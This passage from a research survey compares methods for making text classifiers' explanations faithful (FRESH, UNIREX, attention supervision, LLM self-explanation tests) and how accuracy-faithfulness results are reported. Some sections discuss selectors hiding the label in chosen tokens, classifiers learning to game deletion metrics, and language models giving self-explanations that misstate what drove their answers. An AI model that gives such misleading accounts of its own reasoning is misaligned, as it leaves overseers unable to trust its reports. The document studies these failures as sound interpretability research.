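| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' method | FRESH |
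|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AG News (topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH scored 1 to 9 points lower than the full-text model, but it was much more stable across random seeds than the older method. On SST, its best variants scored between 0.80 and 0.82, while the older method ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

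The loss was largest on SST, where sentences average 17 words and the predictor receives only three or four. Full film reviews average 728 words, so 30% is more than 200 words, and reviewers tend to repeat their verdict. In Jain and colleagues' user study, people correctly classified 84% of film reviews from a randomly chosen passage of that length. Hiding most of a long review therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, whichever part the selector keeps.

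### What the selection step leaves unexplained

Suppose a review calls the acting "great" and the plot "dull". The selector weighs the two words, classifies the review as positive, and passes only "great" to the predictor, which outputs "positive". The rationale correctly identifies the predictor's only input, but it doesn't explain why "great" outweighed "dull", which was the difficult part of the decision and was made by the selector. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't readily explain why the selector chose a rationale or how the predictor used it.

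In the extreme case, the selector encodes the label in its choice of tokens, such as the full stops and commas that EVAL-X is meant to catch. Training the two parts together encourages this, because it rewards the selector for anything that helps the predictor. FRESH removes this reward, since its selector gets no feedback on whether the second classifier succeeded. A code could still arise by accident. If the first classifier gives commas high scores in negative reviews, the second can learn that a comma means "negative".

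Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, avoid most of this problem by using the same calculation for selection and prediction. Their model splits a document into sentences, and BERT labels each sentence without seeing the others. The final label comes from the sentence with the highest confidence score. If $c_i$ is the confidence for sentence $i$ and $\ell_i$ is the classification loss on it, training minimises

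$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}$$

where a lower $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the most confident sentences. The weights add up to 1, so the model can only reduce the total by being confident about sentences that lead to the right label. The confidence for a sentence doesn't depend on the rest of the document, so the selection can't carry hidden information about it. What remains unexplained is which words in the chosen sentence mattered.

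This design reduced accuracy much more on some datasets than on others. On FEVER, where one sentence is usually enough to check a claim, accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 90.2% for ordinary BERT. On MultiRC, it was 66.8% compared with 67.7%, even though the human rationales there always contain several sentences. On film reviews, it fell from 90.1% to 60.6%. Glockner and colleagues attribute this drop partly to the small training set and long documents, but mainly to the design itself, because a review usually contains evidence for both labels. When they also trained the model to pick the sentences that people had marked, accuracy on film reviews rose to 85.8%.

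### UNIREX

Another approach is to let the classifier see the full text and reward faithfulness during training. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, train a classifier together with an extractor, which gives every word a score. (They are not the Chan and colleagues who proposed diagnosticity.) The training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

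$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, and the $\alpha$s set how much the other terms count. $L_{\text{plaus}}$ penalises the extractor when its scores don't match a human rationale. The two faithfulness terms compare the classifier's loss on the full text $x$, on the rationale $r$, and on the text without the rationale:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(-m_c,\ \ell(x) - \ell(x \setminus r)\big) + m_c$$

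$$L_{\text{suff}} = \max\big(-m_s,\ \ell(r) - \ell(x)\big) + m_s$$

Here $\ell$ is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. In the earlier example, the probability of "positive" was 0.90 for "The acting is great" and 0.30 without "great". The losses are 0.11 and 1.20, and the first minus the second is about −1.10. If the margin $m_c$ is 1, $L_{\text{comp}}$ is already 0, and making the classifier even worse without "great" would not lower $L_{\text{comp}}$ further. Without a margin, training could keep lowering the objective by making the classifier more and more wrong on damaged texts.

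Selecting the top-scored words isn't differentiable, so the faithfulness terms can't directly train a separate extractor to pick better words. Instead, they make the classifier depend more on the words already picked. In another version, the extractor and classifier share most of their parameters, so the faithfulness terms affect both.

Chan and colleagues summarise their results in a combined score, but the separate figures are more useful for judging the loss in accuracy. The simplest comparison leaves out the human rationales and uses integrated gradients as the extractor. These are the results for an ordinary classifier, one trained with the faithfulness terms, and a version of FRESH. Performance is accuracy on SST and CoS-E, and macro-F1 on the other datasets.

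| Dataset | Performance, ordinary | Performance, UNIREX | Performance, FRESH | Compr., ordinary | Compr., UNIREX | Compr., FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 93.8 | 93.0 | 78.8 | 0.119 | 0.292 | 0.219 |
| Film reviews | 95.3 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 0.134 | 0.505 | 0.234 |
| CoS-E (everyday knowledge) | 63.6 | 63.6 | 24.8 | 0.216 | 0.297 | 0.037 |
| MultiRC | 69.8 | 66.2 | 64.5 | 0.162 | 0.505 | 0.176 |
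| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow?) | 90.8 | 90.3 | 72.9 | 0.308 | 0.330 | 0.120 |

Training for faithfulness lowered task performance by at most 3.6 points, and not at all on CoS-E. Even the drop on MultiRC is uncertain, because UNIREX's score there had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three seeds. FRESH's performance dropped far more on three of the datasets, and on CoS-E it did little better than guessing among five answers. Its sufficiency is perfect by design, since the predictor receives only the rationale as input, but this doesn't guarantee good comprehensiveness.

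The gains in comprehensiveness are less impressive than they look. Chan and colleagues used only three steps for integrated gradients, because more would have made training too slow. With 50 steps, the ordinary SST classifier reached 0.265 without retraining, which is most of the way to 0.292. The best UNIREX version on SST, a separate extractor trained on all the terms, reached 0.319 with 93.8% accuracy, but its comprehensiveness had a standard deviation of 0.090. However, the trained extractor is more than 100 times faster than 50 steps of integrated gradients.

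A control experiment on SST raises a more basic concern. Chan and colleagues replaced the extractor with scores that had nothing to do with the classifier, and trained the classifier to depend on those:

| Source of the rationale | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 94.1 | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Words that people marked | 93.8 | 0.232 | 0.249 |
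| Words that people did not mark | 93.5 | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| Integrated gradients | 93.0 | 0.292 | 0.171 |

Integrated gradients did best on both faithfulness measures. But training the classifier on words that people had *not* marked gave about the same comprehensiveness as training it on the marked words. Apparently a classifier can learn to lose confidence when almost any chosen set of words is missing, with little change in accuracy. This is a milder form of what Hsia and colleagues achieved with their wrapper. The higher comprehensiveness score may mean that the classifier now relies on those words when classifying a full review, or only that it has learned to react to their removal.

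Training on one faithfulness score doesn't necessarily improve the other. When trained with only the comprehensiveness term, the shared-parameter version scored 0.350 on comprehensiveness and 0.310 on sufficiency. With both terms, it scored 0.302 and 0.113, at almost the same accuracy.

### Training towards human rationales

UNIREX can also train the extractor on human rationales alone, which targets plausibility rather than faithfulness. On film reviews, agreement with the human rationales reached 94.3 out of 100, compared with 8.9 for integrated gradients. The classifier's macro-F1 was 95.8, slightly above the ordinary model's. But comprehensiveness was only 0.024, compared with 0.134 for integrated gradients. The extractor had learned which parts of a review people mark, but its training did not connect those parts to the classifier's predictions.

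Rationales that match human ones can mislead people about a model's prediction, even when they are the predictor's only input. Chan and colleagues trained a select-then-predict model to choose the words that people had marked, then showed its rationales for 50 SST sentences to five annotators, who guessed the model's label correctly only 41% of the time. In one case, the model labelled the sentence "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" positive. The annotators could see which words the predictor had received, but not how it got from those words to the wrong label.

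Hate-speech researchers often supervise the classifier's own attention instead of a separate extractor. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised rational attention (SRA), which penalizes the squared difference between the model's attention weights and annotators' word highlights. The penalty applies only to offensive or hateful posts, since normal posts have no highlights.

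On HateXplain, SRA raised a measure of overlap with human highlights from 0.130 to 0.539, and its accuracy was 0.696, compared with 0.690 for ordinary BERT. Eilertsen and colleagues describe SRA's explanations as more faithful, but the results were mixed. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, while comprehensiveness worsened from 0.447 to 0.417.

This mixed result isn't surprising, because the penalty applies to only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, and SRA uses that same head to explain predictions. The head can learn to match the highlights while the classifier gets much of its information through the others.

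### Two methods on English and Portuguese hate speech

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared SRA with masked rationale prediction (MRP), which trains a model to predict hidden parts of the human highlights before it learns the labels. The paper tested both methods on HateXplain and HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments about politicians.

They also varied how they combined annotations when annotators disagreed. The usual approach, a majority vote, discards minority opinions. Their "soft" variants keep them, so a word highlighted by one of three annotators gets a target of about 0.33.

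| Dataset and variant | Accuracy | Overlap with highlights | Comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, MRP, majority vote | 0.704 | 0.141 | 0.479 | 0.652 |
| English, MRP, soft | 0.704 | 0.498 | 0.370 | 0.513 |
| English, SRA, majority vote | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.417 | 0.442 |
| Portuguese, MRP, majority vote | 0.902 | 0.447 | 0.158 | 0.123 |
| Portuguese, MRP, soft | 0.918 | 0.347 | 0.190 | 0.553 |
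| Portuguese, SRA, majority vote | 0.904 | 0.716 | 0.454 | 0.430 |

The two English MRP variants had the same accuracy, but their comprehensiveness scores were 0.479 and 0.370. The variant with the lower score agreed much more with the human highlights. On the Portuguese data, the most accurate variant had a comprehensiveness of 0.190, while SRA scored 0.454 with an accuracy 0.014 lower. That accuracy gap is about 10 of the 700 test comments and could easily be due to chance.

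The most accurate Portuguese variant did, however, beat SRA on soft comprehensiveness (the last column), which weakens words instead of removing them. Across all the Portuguese variants, the correlation between the two kinds of comprehensiveness was 0.01. Whether accuracy and faithfulness conflict on this dataset therefore depends on how one measures faithfulness.

Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, so they can't tell whether differences between variants are larger than the variation between training runs. Their English baseline figures, including 0.479, are identical to those Eilertsen and colleagues reported, so some may not be new runs. All the explanations are attention weights, which Muscato and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect how the model reaches its predictions. They also take attention from different layers and heads for MRP and SRA, so a gap between the methods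 could come from the choice of head.

Measured faithfulness can depend as much on the attribution method as on the training. When Mathew and colleagues trained BERT on human highlights, comprehensiveness rose for LIME attributions and fell for attention attributions. It is therefore too early to say whether training on human rationales generally makes a classifier's explanations more or less faithful.

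### Is a trade-off necessary?

One reason to expect a trade-off is that a classifier that has to satisfy an extra condition can't fit its training data better than the best classifier without that condition. But the best classifier may already satisfy the condition, as in the "excellent" and "superb" example, in which case adding it doesn't worsen the fit. The argument also applies only to training data, and an extra condition sometimes helps a model label new texts.

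Making explanations faithful can reduce a classifier's performance. Restricting the predictor to one sentence lowered its score by almost 30 points on film reviews, but by only 0.1 on fact checking. The loss depends on how much of the evidence the restriction hides. It is much smaller with methods that let the finished model see the full text, such as UNIREX and training on masked texts.

In some recent experiments, accuracy and faithfulness both improved. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains RoBERTa to sort short customer requests by purpose. The objective penalises the distance between the model's own integrated gradients and a set of target scores. The targets combine integrated gradients from a previously trained RoBERTa, LIME scores from the language model Llama-3-8B, and scores from Llama-3-8B when its prompt lists all possible labels.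 The list is meant to favour words that separate similar labels. For example, "check" helps to distinguish a request to check an alarm from a request to set one, but "alarm" doesn't.

On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 labels, accuracy rose from 92.63% to 93.51%, comprehensiveness rose from 56.73 to 68.21, and sufficiency improved from 35.87 to 23.98 (lower is better). All three measures also improved on each of three datasets when the model had only five training examples per label. Using only the scores from the earlier RoBERTa as targets, without help from a larger model, still raised accuracy on the full Banking77 data to 93.02% and comprehensiveness to 61.75.

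The paper gives no error bars, so the gain of 0.88 points in accuracy may partly be luck. The gain in comprehensiveness is larger but harder to interpret. The paper divides comprehensiveness by the original probability, which removes one effect of the model's confidence, but a model that relies on fewer words still has an advantage. Training a model to match scores that emphasise a few distinctive keywords could raise comprehensiveness by making the model rely on fewer words.

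The studies of UNIREX, SRA and the variants that Muscato and colleagues tested also compare comprehensiveness before and after changing the classifier. Edin and colleagues showed that such comparisons can favour one model even when the attributions for both are perfect. Comparisons of accuracy don't have this problem, so these studies provide better evidence that the training does little harm to accuracy than that it improves faithfulness. To help test faithfulness, researchers could plant a token that determines the label in the data for both an ordinary classifier and one trained for faithfulness, then check which model's attributions identify it more often.

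## Large language models as classifiers that name their own important words

Someone who wants to sort reviews no longer has to train a classifier. They can ask a large language model whether a review is positive or negative, and then ask which words mattered. This second answer is called a self-explanation because it comes from the same model as the prediction.

A self-explanation takes one extra question and usually reads well, but the listed words may not have affected the label. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a language model has no access to the process that produced its prediction and generates the explanation as it does any other text. They add that asking for an explanation can itself change the prediction.

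The usual tests are also harder to run. Comprehensiveness requires the probability of the label, but many commercial models return only text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that the size of these models and their owners' secrecy make gradient-based checks nearly impossible.

### Redacting the words that a model names

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, developed a check that needs only the model's replies. For a film review, it works like this:

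1. Ask the model for the sentiment, and allow the answers "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown". Mention that a placeholder may hide some of the words.
2. Discard the review if the answer is wrong.
3. Ask for the most important words, without which the model could not determine the sentiment.
4. Replace those words in the review with the placeholder.
5. Repeat the question from step 1 in a new session, using the redacted review.

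The explanation counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the review. The test uses a new session because, with the earlier conversation still in its context, the model might change its answer to fit that conversation.

Madsen and colleagues tested two other kinds of self-explanation in the same way. In a redaction, the model hides the important words itself. In a counterfactual, it makes a small edit that should reverse its answer. For example, Llama 2 rejected an applicant for a software job. When asked for an edit that would reverse the decision, it changed the applicant's biology degree to one in computer science. It accepted the edited CV in a new session, so this explanation passed.

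The models, all now old, were Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). The tasks were IMDB reviews, two sets of questions about short stories (bAbI-1 and MCTest), and RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another. No type of explanation was the most faithful for every model and task. On IMDB, counterfactuals were the most faithful for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and redactions for Falcon 40B. The larger Llama 2's lists of important words were faithful on RTE and bAbI-1 but not on IMDB, while its counterfactuals were faithful only on IMDB. Rewording the prompts barely changed that model's results. Madsen and colleagues concluded that self-explanations can't be trusted in general.

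A model can fail this check even if it names a word it used, because other words in the review may support the same label. A model can also pass by listing most of the review, or because the placeholders prompt it to answer "unknown". Redacting the same number of random words would show how often a model passes for either of these reasons.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to such tests because a language model may ignore the text and answer from what it already knows, or refuse to answer when the text is unnatural. This makes a pass harder to interpret than a failure. If the label stays the same after the listed words are redacted, those words weren't necessary for it, wherever the answer came from.

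A further criticism, made in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency* (2023), is that these tests measure only self-consistency, the agreement between a model's explanations and its behaviour. The paper also reports that different tests gave different results for the same models and data. It proposes comparing two sets of SHAP scores, one for the answer and one for the explanation, to see whether both depend on the same input words. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) points out that a model can give a consistent explanation but reach its answer in another way. This is a serious problem for explanations that describe a chain of reasoning, but less so for a list of words that the label supposedly depends on, because redacting those words tests that dependence directly.

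### Raising accuracy without raising faithfulness

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, ran an experiment that separates accuracy from the faithfulness of self-explanations. They trained two Tulu-2 models (versions of Llama 2) either on correct labels or on the words that mattered most to the model's own predictions. They found those words by redacting each word in turn, a method called leave-one-out.

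They then asked each model for the single most important word, and measured how often redacting it changed the label:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, trained on labels | Accuracy, trained on words | Faithful, original | Faithful, trained on labels | Faithful, trained on words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tweet sentiment | 0.737 | 0.896 | 0.804 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.300 |
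| 7B, SNLI | 0.760 | 0.911 | 0.685 | 0.199 | 0.161 | 0.457 |
| 7B, AG News | 0.750 | 0.904 | 0.532 | 0.248 | 0.127 | 0.199 |
| 13B, tweet sentiment | 0.712 | 0.901 | 0.788 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.255 |
| 13B, SNLI | 0.814 | 0.918 | 0.653 | 0.177 | 0.182 | 0.299 |
| 13B, AG News | 0.815 | 0.905 | 0.597 | 0.185 | 0.099 | 0.281 |

Training on labels raised accuracy to about 0.9 in every case, but never raised the faithfulness score by more than 0.006. On AG News, the score fell by about half. The explanations may not have become worse, though, because a more confident classifier is less likely to change its label when one word is removed.

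Training on important words improved faithfulness in five of the six cases. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but their figures show large losses on SNLI and AG News. On AG News, the 7B model lost 22 points of accuracy and its explanations became slightly less faithful. Training on the other kinds of explanation did less damage there. For example, the 13B model trained on redactions had an accuracy of 0.807, and its redactions became more faithful.

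The low scores are partly due to the test, because in most tweets no single word could have passed it. On a sample of 1,000 tweets, redacting the word that the original 7B model named changed its label 12% of the time, compared with 34% for the word whose redaction lowered the label's probability most. With only two labels, that second word is also the one most likely to flip the label, so 34% is probably close to the maximum for a single word.

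### Tests on newer models

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. Each model labelled film reviews and e-SNLI sentence pairs, edited them to reverse its own label, and then classified the edited texts. Larger models succeeded more often. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

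This may reflect better writing as much as better self-knowledge. Changing "great" to "terrible" removes one piece of evidence and adds another, so the label could flip because of "terrible" even if "great" did not matter. A successful counterfactual is therefore weaker evidence about the original words than a successful redaction.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models: three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. In one task, a model scored a prompt's risk from 1 to 5 and named the three kinds of risk that most influenced the score. Each of the 100 artificial prompts combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety rules).

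Because the risky passages were separate, Pawar and colleagues could measure a passage's necessity by deleting it and recording how often the score changed. To measure its sufficiency, they kept that passage, deleted the other risky ones, and recorded how often the score stayed the same. They ran each altered prompt three times. This approach does not require access to probabilities, but three runs give only a rough estimate.

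The order in which the models named the risks had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with necessity and 0.58 with sufficiency. In 26% of prompts, an unnamed risk was more necessary than at least one of the named ones. This happened in 58% of cases on a second task, matching clients with financial advisers, partly because the models had 18 client details to choose from. The models named jailbreak attempts most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the risk score more. Someone reading only the explanations could therefore misjudge what drove the scores.

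More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which risks to name. The share of prompts in which an unnamed risk had a higher sufficiency fell from 25% without reasoning to 3% at high effort. On the advisers task, the share fell from 76% to 40%, but the order of the named details did not improve steadily. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the models that scored risk best also explained their scores best.

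*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides more favourable evidence. It tests whether a model's self-explanation helps observers, which are also language models, predict what the model will do on related inputs. Explanations from the best of the 18 models tested corrected about a third of the observers' wrong predictions. Faithfulness increased with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones.

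Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, set a stricter standard by requiring an explanation to contain enough information to account for the output. They ask the model to write other inputs that fit its explanation, then compare its outputs on those inputs with the original output. Suppose a model calls a review positive and explains that the reviewer praised the acting. If it also writes reviews that praise the acting but condemn the plot, and labels them negative, the explanation was not sufficient.

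The result depends on which other inputs one considers. For example, the explanation would be sufficient in a collection where everyone who praises the acting also likes the film. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another, unless every input that fits the explanation gives the same output. They use the model's own inputs because these reflect what the model treats as possible.

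They found that explanations were generally insufficient and that the explanations' scores correlated only weakly with accuracy or model size. This does not contradict the more favourable study, since an explanation can improve an observer's predictions while leaving out things that matter. Both studies cover written explanations, so they provide only indirect evidence about lists of words.

### How the question changes the answer

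Changing what a prompt asks for can matter, even though the original Llama 2 checks suggested that its wording hardly does. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to identify the key evidence before editing a text, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked, but they reversed the label less often. The explanations were therefore less faithful, although a developer judging them by appearance would have chosen this prompt.

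In a study of explanation languages by Banerjee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B read in Hindi that it was raining and a woman took an umbrella, and correctly inferred that she used it because of the rain. When it had to explain itself in Hindi, it quoted both the rain and the umbrella, and masking those words changed its label. Its English explanation was fluent but quoted only the rain, and masking that left the label unchanged, so the explanation omitted the words that probably mattered most.

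People's reactions do not guard well against this. Banerjee and colleagues found that how convincing people rated an explanation correlated at 0.67 with how much it overlapped with human rationales. *Mind the Gap*, which tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, reports that self-explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully match the models' actual reasoning.

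### DeepSeek-R1 and evidence from another classifier

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, studied how explanations differ between right and wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, labelled texts from three datasets and explained each label. Its accuracy was 96.5% on IMDB, 84.7% on AG News and 96.9% on WikiOntology, a set of short descriptions with 15 possible categories.

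Patil also trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks. In these, a word's contribution to a class is its weight for that class multiplied by its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in the collection. Words with positive contributions support the class and words with negative contributions contradict it. For each text, Patil took up to five of the strongest words of each kind and calculated what share of them appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. These are the averages with logistic regression as the linear classifier:

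| Dataset | Supporting words, right answers | Supporting words, wrong answers | Contradicting words, right answers | Contradicting words, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
| AG News | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.154 | 0.247 |
| IMDB | 0.277 | 0.212 | 0.130 | 0.198 |

On all three datasets, explanations of right answers mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones than explanations of wrong answers. The pattern was the same with a second type of linear classifier and with three or seven words instead of five.

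These scores don't measure faithfulness, as Patil acknowledges, because the supporting and contradicting words come from a different model. If DeepSeek-R1 relied on "superb" and the linear classifier on "excellent", a faithful explanation would get no credit.

The pattern could appear even if every explanation were faithful. Patil describes a word as supporting or contradicting the class that the linear classifier predicts. If this classifier correctly classifies a review as positive, but DeepSeek-R1 classifies it as negative because of the word "dull", a faithful explanation would mention "dull", which counts as a contradicting word. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes would then produce more contradicting words simply because the two models disagreed.

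Patil checked whether the linear classifier's words mattered to DeepSeek-R1. On AG News, DeepSeek-R1 was 84.8% accurate with supporting words removed and 85.4% accurate with random words removed, so it barely depended on the supporting ones. Removing contradicting words raised accuracy to 87.7%. However, the linear classifier's prediction determined which words to remove, so the edited texts may have given DeepSeek-R1 a hint about the answer.

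### Comparing right and wrong predictions from one model

Splitting one model's predictions into right and wrong ones is useful, even though the scores don't measure faithfulness. The model and prompt stay the same, which avoids many of the problems of comparing different classifiers. Replacing the linear classifier with a faithfulness test would show whether a model's explanations become less faithful when its labels are wrong.

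Accuracy and faithfulness need not go together, because a faithful explanation describes what the model used, whether or not the label is right. When the label is wrong, a developer can also use the explanation to see how the mistake happened. A model can also label a review correctly but name words that had no effect on the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same distinction for self-explanations.

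Madsen, Chandar and Reddy's check can't make this comparison because it discards wrong predictions. They excluded these because a model that mistakes a positive review for a negative one, and is then asked to edit it to be negative, could pass without changing a word. Kalyvas and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the opposite of the model's own label.

Models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so those labels may flip more easily whichever words are redacted. Explanations of wrong answers would then seem more faithful than they are. Redacting random words as a baseline, separately for right and wrong answers, would help correct for this.

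*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored attributions separately for right and wrong answers to questions about images. Its method's deletion scores, where lower is better, were almost the same for both, at 0.171 and 0.176.

If the same were true of text classifiers, a faithful explanation would not be a sign that the label was right. A persuasive explanation isn't a sign of this either. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found self-explanations convincing even when the prediction was wrong, which can make errors harder to notice.

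### Computed attributions for large models

Researchers with access to a model's weights can compute which words affect its label instead of relying on the words it names. Doi and colleagues did this for a sample of tweets by redacting each word in turn. Redacting the words found this way changed the label two to three times as often as redacting the words the models named. The comparison favours the computed attributions, since they use the same redactions as the test, but it still shows that these models often failed to name words that mattered more to their labels.

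In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, gradient attributions were often worse than random selections of words. An attribution isn't necessarily more faithful than a self-explanation just because it comes from the model's internal calculations.

AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to large transformers. Yuan and colleagues found it competitive with other existing methods, but they tested it on visual reasoning rather than text classification. It also required 87 GB of memory for a sequence of about 3,000 tokens. Redacting one word at a time needs less memory but takes one run of the model per word, or about 200 runs for a 200-word review, while a self-explanation takes a single extra question.

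## How researchers report the two measures together

Researchers who measure both accuracy and faithfulness can print the results in separate columns, plot one measure against the other, set a minimum accuracy before comparing faithfulness, or combine everything into one score. These formats can favour different models even when the results are the same. Take four invented classifiers trained for one task, and assume for now that their comprehensiveness scores are comparable:

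| Classifier | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.20 |

### Columns, plots and minimum accuracy

The simplest format is a separate column for each measure. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* reports accuracy, comprehensiveness and sufficiency this way, so readers can weigh them for themselves. Keeping the two deletion measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, separate is important because they can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues show that a third faithfulness measure, infidelity, can also disagree with them. Infidelity is the average squared error when attribution scores are used to predict how a change in the input will change the output. Separate columns show all the scores but don't determine whether to use A, B or C.

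A plot of accuracy against faithfulness doesn't settle that either, but it quickly shows which models to rule out. D can be ruled out because A has the same comprehensiveness score and is much more accurate. A, B and C are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other classifier is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Together they form the Pareto frontier.

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, trained classifiers specifically to map out such a frontier. Each classifier minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

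$$L = w_1L_{\text{class}} + w_2L_{\text{rationale}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. $L_{\text{rationale}}$ is low when the words people marked give the correct label a higher score than random words from the same text do. An optimisation algorithm picks a range of weights for the two losses, and each pair of weights produces one classifier. Resck and colleagues then look for the Pareto-optimal classifiers. They tested this on hate speech, tweets and film reviews, and report that explanations became much more plausible with little or no loss in performance. Their frontier shows plausibility. They measured faithfulness separately, using comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but the same kind of plot works for faithfulness.

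Being on the frontier isn't a high standard. Unless two models tie for the highest accuracy, the most accurate model is always on the frontier, even if its attributions are no better than random. A model can also be on the frontier because of small differences that are due to luck, so a plot should show how much each model's results vary between seeds.

Setting a minimum accuracy lets researchers choose the classifier with the best comprehensiveness among those that qualify. If the minimum is 0.90, only A and B qualify, and B has the better comprehensiveness. Lowering the minimum to 0.85 would make C the winner, and raising it to 0.95 would leave only A. Because the choice depends on the minimum, researchers should set it before they see the faithfulness scores.

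*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies a threshold like this to models that predict numbers from tabular data, keeping every model whose mean squared error is within 15% of the lowest. On California Housing, a house-price dataset, the lowest error was 0.200, so the 16 models with errors up to 0.230 qualified. All 16 came from the same family of methods. On a wine-quality dataset, 27 models qualified. The paper then counts how often two explanation methods break rules about how explanations should respond to known changes. Someone choosing a model would add a final step and pick the one with the fewest violations.

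The paper uses 15% because the number of qualifying models was fairly stable around that value. This makes the set less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that every model in it is accurate enough to use. The same rule would also be strict if the best model were very accurate. If that model makes errors on 5% of texts, a 15% increase allows an error rate of up to 5.75%, so the minimum accuracy would be 94.25%. Of the four invented classifiers, only A would qualify.

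### One combined score

A combined score ranks every model, but the ranking depends on choices that the score itself doesn't show. Chan and colleagues introduced one called normalised relative gain (NRG) to compare UNIREX with other methods. On each measure, the worst method in the comparison gets 0, the best gets 1, and the rest fall in between. If $z_i$ is the result for method $i$ and higher is better, then

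$$\mathrm{NRG}(z_i) = \frac{z_i - \min(Z)}{\max(Z) - \min(Z)}$$

where $Z$ is the set of results for all the methods. For sufficiency, where lower is better, the numerator is $\max(Z) - z_i$. The composite score is

$$\mathrm{CNRG} = \frac{F + P + T}{3}$$

Here $F$ is the average NRG of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, $P$ is the average NRG of two measures of overlap with human rationales, and $T$ is the NRG of task performance. Chan and colleagues allow unequal weights but weight the three parts equally by default. With equal weights, comprehensiveness makes up only a sixth of the total, and plausibility ($P$) counts as much as faithfulness ($F$).

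Applying the same method to just accuracy and comprehensiveness reveals two problems. The table shows the combined scores for A, B and C by themselves, then with D added, and then with a different weak model, E, which has an accuracy of 0.85 and a comprehensiveness of 0:

| Classifier | A, B and C only | With D | With E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
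| D | – | 0 | – |
| E | – | – | 0 |

With only three classifiers, A scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for comprehensiveness, while B scores 0.5 for both. Both average 0.5, so the combined score can't distinguish A, which is accurate but has the worst explanations, from B, which is balanced.

The ranking also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding D, which has low accuracy, stretches the accuracy scale, so the gap between A and C shrinks from the whole scale to a quarter of it, and C ranks first. Adding E stretches the comprehensiveness scale, which puts A first and C behind B. Nobody would choose D or E, and neither is on the Pareto frontier, but adding one or the other reverses the order of A, B and C, even though nothing about those three has changed.

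Fixed reference points would solve this second problem. For accuracy, 0 could stand for always predicting the most common class and 1 for a perfect score. For faithfulness, 0 could stand for random attributions and 1 for the best possible deletion order. But a high score on one measure would still make up for a low score on the other.

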